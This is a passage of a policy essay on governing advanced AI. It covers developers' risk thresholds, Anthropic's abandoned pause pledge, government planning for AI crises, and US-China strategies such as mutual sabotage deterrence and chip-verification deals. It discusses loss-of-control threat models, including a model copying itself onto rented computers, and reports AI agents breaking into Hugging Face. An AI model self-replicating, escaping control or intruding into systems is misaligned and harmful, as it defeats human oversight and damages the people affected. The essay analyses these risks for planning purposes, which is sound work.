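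Even a company with a single, written threshold may not know whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic says its thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are available.

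The developer makes the final judgment. At OpenAI, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets no threshold for the probability of such harm, so two reviewers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to release the model.

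OpenAI has begun to let outsiders check more of its work. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The blogger thezvi welcomed the choice in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. A court may also judge the company's practices. California sued OpenAI that month, and the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

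### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

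The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also says that ambiguous thresholds weaken the public case for action, that the American political climate has turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. It cites a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

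A lone pause by a careful developer could make the world more or less safe, depending on how much of its work moves to less careful developers. Suppose two companies each do 10 units of work, and each unit carries a risk of 0.5 at the careful company and 2 at the careless one. The total risk is 5 + 20 = 25. If the careful company pauses and a share *s* of its work moves to the careless one, the total becomes 20 + 20*s*. The pause reduces the risk if *s* is below 0.25 and increases it if *s* is higher. Anthropic may be right that the share would be high, but it doesn't give an estimate in its announcement or in the introduction to the policy. The example also leaves out the loss of safety research, which would strengthen Anthropic's argument, and the chance that other developers would follow the pause, which would weaken it.

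The policy still requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also includes some commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. These commitments are similar to the conditional restraint in the trust game, and they need some way to verify what competitors do. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July. According to Anthropic, one revision, in April, let the trust that helps to oversee the company request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

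Both companies changed their rules as their models approached the levels at which the rules would have been most demanding. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Such changes can be reasonable, because people who wrote thresholds in 2023 knew little about the models of 2026. But a company gives up little by making a commitment it can rewrite at the last moment, so the commitment is less credible than a costly signal.

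### What would a government have to be able to do?

Developers' thresholds trigger measures only by developers. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. Someone would have to detect it, and an agency with legal powers over the companies that own the computers would have to take charge. California already requires developers to report serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027, but a report achieves little unless its recipient can act on it.

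Mengesha and colleagues therefore adapted capabilities-based planning to AI. They chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, AI-enabled biological attacks, and AI-enabled cyber attacks. For each class they picked three yes-or-no questions, which have eight possible combinations of answers, and looked for a scenario to match each combination.

| Threat class | What varies between scenarios |
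|---|---|
| Loss of control | Whether access to the AI is concentrated; whether the harm is tangible; whether AI has begun to improve itself |
| Concentration of power | Whether anyone intends the outcome; whether the actor is authorised to use the AI this way; whether a human approves the key action |
| Biological attack | Whether anyone intends the outcome; whether the actor is authorised; whether access is concentrated |
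| Cyber attack | Whether anyone intends the outcome; whether access is concentrated; whether a human approves the key action |

The scenarios from Mengesha and colleagues are meant to cover very different futures without ranking them by likelihood. In three of the four classes, they include scenarios both with and without hostile intent, so a planner doesn't have to decide which is more likely. An older American list was less varied. Of its 15 national planning scenarios, 12 were about terrorism, and this skewed the capabilities that officials went on to build.

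The paper then lists 65 capabilities a government might need, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI system. For each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates: whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores the capability's effectiveness and the harm it does to others, each from 1 to 3.

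A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. The pilot tried five.

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it is |
|---|---|
| No regret | Needed, at least partly effective, and not severely harmful |
| Decisive only | Able to change the course of the crisis, and not severely harmful |
| Do no harm | At least partly effective, at a cost only in money and effort |
| No substitute | At least partly effective and irreplaceable |
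| Worst case | At least partly effective and irreplaceable, in a scenario that threatens human existence |

Suppose the only way to stop a runaway model is to shut down a country's main data centres, which would also cut off its hospitals and banks. The ability to do this would fail the first three rules because of the harm, but it would count under "no substitute", and also under "worst case" if the model threatened human existence. Mengesha and colleagues call the "no substitute" rule minimax, but it counts the scenarios in which a capability is irreplaceable, whereas ordinary minimax compares the largest losses.

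### What the pilot found

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this result holds up, a government could start preparing before it has agreed on how much risk to accept. But the rules agree partly because every one of them requires a capability to be at least partly effective. The ranking changed a lot when the researchers counted only decisive capabilities. Mobilising institutions then qualified in just 4 percent of scenarios, and cutting off a deployed AI system qualified in 32 percent, the most of any capability.

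In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable, while biological scenarios needed few. If a response needs 12 capabilities and each has an independent 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them work is 28 percent. Making one of them perfect raises it to 31 percent. A government that prepared in the usual way, by fixing one gap at a time, would see little improvement until it had fixed most of them.

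I would not put much weight on the number 12. It is the highest count for any scenario, not an average, and when several scenarios fitted a combination, Mengesha and colleagues chose the more severe one. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. The paper also gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another. The team acknowledges most of these limits and says it considers the specific ranking tentative.

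The method would have other limits even with a full panel. No government has had to recapture a runaway model, so an expert's view of what would work is an informed guess. If the scenarios all count equally, whoever compiles the list decides what matters, but weighting them by likelihood would require the predictions the method tries to avoid. Planners can also use the method to identify what a government should have ready, but they would still need signposts to decide when to start paying for it.

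### Official plans for losing control

The British government has scenarios for AI but has not derived a list of capabilities from them. In June 2026 its Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five possible worlds, including "Take-off" and "Slow Burn". Mengesha and colleagues object that it explores what the world might be like but not what the government would need to do. They found that each of their own scenarios could happen in at least two of the five worlds, but few fitted Slow Burn. An official who expects slow progress could therefore reasonably consider most of their list unnecessary.

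Britain also classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure, rather than an acute one that could become an emergency. This suits gradual effects on jobs or public debate, but not an attack like July's, which took three days. Because of this classification, Mengesha and colleagues regard the National Capabilities Assessment as the only current way for Britain to prepare for an AI emergency, and they note that no department is responsible for working out what capabilities Britain would need.

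In October 2025 researchers at RAND argued for planning a response to loss of control and published an initial outline. Mengesha and colleagues credit such work with depth but point out that it covers only one kind of threat.

A plan for loss of control also has to define the term. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, found no agreed definition and proposed three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. An emergency plan is most useful for bounded loss of control. Nobody can respond after strict loss of control, so a government can only try to prevent it.

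For prevention, Stix and colleagues recommend controlling where an organisation uses a model, what tools the model has and what it is allowed to do with them. They avoid relying on estimates of the model's capabilities or propensities, which they consider too poorly understood. Their approach is even more cautious than a capability threshold, since it would still work if the tests missed something.

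### Assume the worst about what?

In their essay *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, RAND researchers Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that American leaders foresaw many of the forces behind the attacks of 11 September, the Arab revolutions and the invasion of Ukraine, but did not plan for their most difficult forms. They want officials to prepare for AI crises now, whether or not they expect rapid progress. Their advice concerns what to prepare for, not what to predict, so it avoids the worst mistake of the Cold War estimators.

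But "the worst" could be a rival that gets ahead, which is a reason to build and deploy AI faster, or an AI system that escapes control, which is a reason to wait for better safeguards. Chorev and Predd want the US government to reduce the risks and also "turbocharge" American competitiveness, but it will sometimes be impossible to do both.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and some safety organisations are already using talk of an arms race and speculative existential risks to justify putting unreliable AI into military systems that would fail traditional safety standards. They think this would make the United States less secure, because adversaries could exploit the AI's flaws. They contrast this approach with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped to develop risk analysis for nuclear power during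 the Cold War. Starr proposed an upper limit on risk of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and believed that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and let society decide how much to accept.

They are right that nobody elected the people who decide what "sufficiently minimize" means. Their remedy works best for a system with a defined job, such as picking out targets, because testers can count its errors. It is harder to use on a general-purpose model that might escape control, because there are no failure rates to compare with a limit like Starr's. A legislature could still set the limit and require the developer to argue that its model meets it. Security framing doesn't always lower standards, since a cyber security threshold led OpenAI to restrict Astra.

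### The cost of acting early and the cost of waiting

The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on limited evidence, may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave them unprepared when harm occurs.

Astra shows some of the drawbacks of acting early. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company also warned that the safeguards could mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security. Anthropic's laboratory trial shows that waiting has a drawback too, because the evidence may always be about last year's model.

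The more loss a measure would itself cause, the more evidence is needed to justify it. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of 50 units, and either monitoring or a long halt would prevent it. Monitoring causes a loss of 1 unit, so it is worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 2 percent. A long halt causes a loss of 20 units, so it is worthwhile only above 40 percent. If a developer merely "cannot rule out" that a model is dangerous, that is a good enough reason for monitoring but not for a halt, unless the loss from a dangerous model is much larger or monitoring would not prevent it. This may be part of why companies have been willing to add safeguards when they were unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, but much less willing to promise to stop.

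Some government measures take so little effort that very little evidence is enough to justify them. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and check which contacts they already have with developers, cloud companies and allied regulators. They cite a Chatham House study which found that in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyber attack of 2017 and the Covid-19 pandemic, governments built such networks of contacts only after the crisis had begun.

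## How can a state plan for advanced AI without knowing what rival states intend?

Developers use capability thresholds to decide when to add safeguards to their own models. A government also has to plan for models that other countries build. It can usually learn more about those countries' data centres and chip factories than about what their leaders would do with a decisive lead.

One response is to model a new plan on NSC 68. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research group founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, writes in the preface to its *Vision for Competitiveness* that the plan is "inspired by the purpose, clarity, and structure of NSC-68". The group wants a strategy for the United States and "the free world" in what it regards as an existential competition.

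The preface takes its purpose from NSC 68, which is to unite a government behind one policy, and repeats Acheson's remark about bludgeoning officials. It also takes the structure, which compares two opposed systems, their ambitions and their capabilities, and then argues for a build-up. It leaves out Kennan and Bohlen's objection that NSC 68 exaggerated Moscow's desire to expand. That exaggeration was the weakest part of the 1950 argument, and a planner who copies the structure could easily copy it too.

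The rivalry over AI resembles the one in 1950 in that two powers distrust each other and a new technology might upset the military balance at a date nobody can predict. But the United States could build more atomic bombs without worrying that they would act on their own, while a hurried AI build-up might produce a system that neither country controls. Private companies also do most of the work on AI. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, calls it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. And Nitze's team could at least use 100 bombs as a threshold, whereas nobody knows what level of AI would give a state a decisive advantage, or whether any level would.

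### Three plans, three kinds of rival

Other strategists concentrate on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and take the danger of losing control of it as seriously as the danger from a rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to deter each other by threatening sabotage. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would endanger even the winner. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published "Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

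| Plan | Assumption about the rival | Objective | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual sabotage | It fears domination enough to attack a project | No state gains sole control of superintelligence | Espionage, sabotage, tracking of chips, chip factories at home |
| Agreement not to race | It puts survival first and understands the danger | No state tries to build superintelligence | Verification and enforcement |
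| Plan A | It will sign a deal that suits it, then cheat if it can | Development slow enough to be safe | Joint control of chips, inspected data centres, a shared limit on capability |

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

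1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence would threaten every other state's survival, and a state that lost control of it would endanger them all.
2. States that fear for their survival will threaten to sabotage such a project, and will do it if necessary.
3. Sabotage is relatively easy, whether by a covert cyber attack on a training run or a strike on a data centre.
4. Therefore no state will dare to make an outright bid for sole control.

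The first premise lets a planner ignore why the rival wants superintelligence, since success and failure would both do harm. The second is the most important premise about intentions, because deterrence fails if the other side would not attack. Suppose a rival has an 80 percent chance of detecting a project, a 50 percent chance of then deciding to attack it, and a 70 percent chance of succeeding if it attacks. Sabotage would have only a 28 percent chance of stopping the project, and an ambitious government might accept that risk.

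Several of the proposed measures would change these numbers. Transparency about data centres would raise the first. An escalation ladder, a list of responses ordered by severity that each side announces in advance, would make the second easier to predict. Building data centres far from cities would reduce deaths from an attack, but it might also make a rival more willing to attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite a precedent for such attacks from the early 1960s, when the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. These cases suggest that a frightened state may tolerate a rival's new weapon if stopping it would risk a major war.

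The main objection to MAIM is that the threat could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state might try a limited attack on a rival's data centres and factories, hoping to contain the fighting. The victim would then have to guess whether the attacker intended to stop there or go further.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that keeping MAIM stable "could require care", and they offer the escalation ladder partly for this reason. But they list defining escalation thresholds and signalling intent among their "wicked problems", which have no clear test of success. A bid for dominance might look like ordinary commercial progress until very late, so it is hard to say what would trigger the first response. Their claim that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers is also hard to test, because an absence of sabotage could mean either that deterrence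 is working or that nobody planned to interfere.

The rest of their strategy depends less on a rival state's aims. They want governments to track chip shipments and to keep terrorists from stealing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The United States and China both have reasons to do this. Making advanced chips at home is a hedge against a war over Taiwan and would be useful whether or not China planned one.

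### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman borrow both of their premises from people who want the United States to race: that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their survival first. They argue that if these premises are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

If rivals understand what superintelligence would do, they have a reason to attack before another state finishes building it, because afterwards their nuclear weapons might no longer protect them. The state building it could avoid this only by keeping the project secret, which its size probably rules out, or by letting rivals stay close enough to think they could win. Losing control of the system would be just as dangerous, since an AI that could defeat a superpower's forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. A decisive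 advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because a gradual rise would let others catch up, but in theory the risk of losing control is highest during a sudden leap. Whoever controlled the system would also have enormous power at home, which might end the democracy that the project was meant to defend.

They conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the others to, as in the trust game.

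The conclusion depends on the premise that states put survival first. Suppose mutual restraint has a value of 0 to a state. If the state races alone, it has some chance of a disaster with a value of −100, and otherwise gains some amount from supremacy. The table shows how large that gain must be for racing alone to be better than mutual restraint.

| Chance of disaster | Value of supremacy that makes racing worthwhile |
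|---|---|
| 5% | Above 5.3 |
| 10% | Above 11.1 |
| 30% | Above 42.9 |
| 50% | Above 100 |

A state that wants only to survive gains little from supremacy over rivals who are holding back, so it holds back too. A state that values supremacy at 20 would race at a 10 percent chance of disaster but not at 30 percent. If everyone believes the technology is dangerous enough, a planner needs to know less about the rival's ambitions. But the planner would still need to know how likely the rival's leaders think disaster is. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

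A critic could reply that China's leaders, or America's, want more than survival. Katzke and Futerman answer that they are only testing the racing argument against its own assumptions. This answer works well against someone who says both countries would race in self-defence, but less well against someone who thinks only the United States is defensive. That person would still have to explain how the United States could win without provoking an attack or losing control.

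### A deal between governments that expect cheating

Plan A relies on inspection rather than on either government trusting the other's promises. The two would jointly control the supply of new chips, find existing chips, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both could inspect. The AI Futures team estimates that customer records and the size of most data centres would let inspectors trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

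In the scenario, existing companies keep training and selling AI under a capability limit that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI systems are about as capable as the most gifted humans, and spend roughly a decade using those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

The plan therefore doesn't assume that China would keep its word, but it does require China to sign. The plan's defenders argue that China would, reasoning from its circumstances much as Kennan did from the Soviet Union's. They say Beijing also worries that AI is moving too fast, and that an enforced tie would suit it because it is behind.

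The same reasoning gives grounds to doubt American consent, since the United States would be giving up a lead. The scenario avoids this problem by assuming that America makes only good choices. In practice, Washington's intentions may be the most uncertain. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

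The hidden chips are another weak point. How much warning other states get depends on how fast secret research improves. As an invented example, suppose a country has 10 million chips and hides 150,000 of them, and building a dangerous system takes as much work as 2 million chips do in a year. At a constant rate, the hidden chips would need about 13 years. If better algorithms let them do 20 percent more each year, they would need about seven years, and if their output doubled every year, less than four.

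The agreement could also collapse for reasons unrelated to AI. If it had a 5 percent chance of failing each year, it would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten years and a 46 percent chance of surviving fifteen. Alexander acknowledges both dangers and cites the Russian-American nuclear treaties, which Moscow suspended in 2023 over Ukraine. He argues that the two governments should therefore move as fast as safety allows and get what they need from the deal within a decade or two.

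### What inspectors could and could not see

If a state can verify an agreement, it can plan around whether it would detect a breach in time rather than whether its rival wants to cheat. Inspectors could check chips, data centres and training runs to verify an agreement not to build superintelligence, such as the one Katzke and Futerman propose.

| Subject | What inspectors could observe | What they could miss |
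|---|---|---|
| Chips | Output of the few advanced factories, sales records | Smuggled chips, older chips with poor records |
| Data centres | Buildings, power use, equipment | Small sites, or chips spread across many places |
| Training runs | Computing use, through monitors on site | Better algorithms, the purpose of a permitted run |

Some of the monitoring technology does not exist yet. Alexander expects it to take one or two years to get ready.

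Katzke and Futerman think verification would work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy. This now seems doubtful, because the leading companies sell the same general-purpose models that they hope to develop into superintelligence. The agreement would therefore have to set a limit that inspectors could measure, such as a cap on the computing power used in one training run. The cap would have to fall as algorithms improved. It would also miss some gains because, as Pruet and colleagues explain, models can now do harder tasks by using more computing power to reason after they are trained. Inspectors would have to watch how companies run models as well as how they train them.

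Each side must be able to detect a breach early enough to respond. Suppose a secret project takes 36 months to become decisive, and the other country needs 12 months to agree on a response and carry it out. Inspectors then have 24 months to find the project. If they have a 10 percent chance of finding it each month, the probability that they find it in time is 92 percent. If better algorithms cut the project to 18 months, the inspectors have six months, and the probability falls to 47 percent. Better algorithms could therefore make a safe agreement unsafe even if neither government breaks it.

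Inspection can also expose a state's secrets, and a list of data centres is useful to a saboteur. Supporters of MAIM see this as partly an advantage, since each side needs to know what it could attack. A government that fears a surprise attack would probably disagree.

Inspectors also cannot tell whether a government will stay in an agreement. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. A state could hedge by keeping its own researchers and chips ready to restart AI development. But if one side can restart quickly, the other gets less warning, so the hedge can recreate the security dilemma.

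### Studying the technology first

Pruet and colleagues ask which technical facts would most help governments judge how AI affects military force, the resources behind national power, and what states can know about each other. They do not plan against any particular rival or forecast when AI will reach a given level. They interviewed senior figures in American national security, none of whom was confident of predicting the future.

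One example concerns submarines that carry nuclear missiles, which deter an attack because they are hard to find. If by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, the next decade would bring a century's worth of progress before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. As in capabilities-based planning, the example describes a class of threat without claiming that China or Russia plans to exploit such advances.

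Pruet and colleagues also show how the technology could affect the temptation to attack. If AI improves gradually as states put more resources into it, the state that is behind can tolerate being behind. If it improves abruptly, that state has a stronger reason to strike first. Suppose the state would lose 40 by attacking, and by waiting would lose 15 if progress is gradual and 90 if it is abrupt. Attacking then has the lower expected loss if the probability of abrupt progress is above one-third. A scientific paper that raised the state's estimate past that threshold could lead it to attack, even if it had never wanted a war.

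Good evidence that progress is gradual might therefore calm a rival more than a promise would, though evidence that progress is sudden could frighten it. The rival's aims still matter, because the loss of 90 depends on what the leading state would do with its advantage.

This approach has two drawbacks. It does not tell a government what to buy or sign, and it relies on AI companies for the answers, even though OpenAI has a commercial interest in what governments conclude. Pruet and colleagues reply, in effect, that remaining ignorant is risky, because if AI does speed up military science, governments that assume it will advance at its historical pace will face growing risks.

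### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued the talks would teach Washington about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It was part of the two countries' trade consultations.

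Later that month, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, each government published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
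| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American text does not commit anyone to talks about superintelligence in the narrower sense. The two governments also want different things from the talks. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump said in Shenzhen in November that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

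Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

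Such a channel could be useful even between hostile governments. If the American AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing would have had to decide whether Washington had ordered the attack. Sending Beijing the agents' records and the means to shut them down would have been much better evidence of an accident than a message calling it one, which Washington could have sent either way.

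Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his statement and Xinhua's broader account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". No written statement from the talks included the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Checking would be difficult because, although inspectors can count chips, they cannot see from outside a command centre whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

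The two governments scheduled the next session of the dialogue for 27 November. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. These limits may slow China whatever its leaders intend. They also give Chinese buyers a reason to hide the chips they have, which would make it harder to verify a later agreement to count them.
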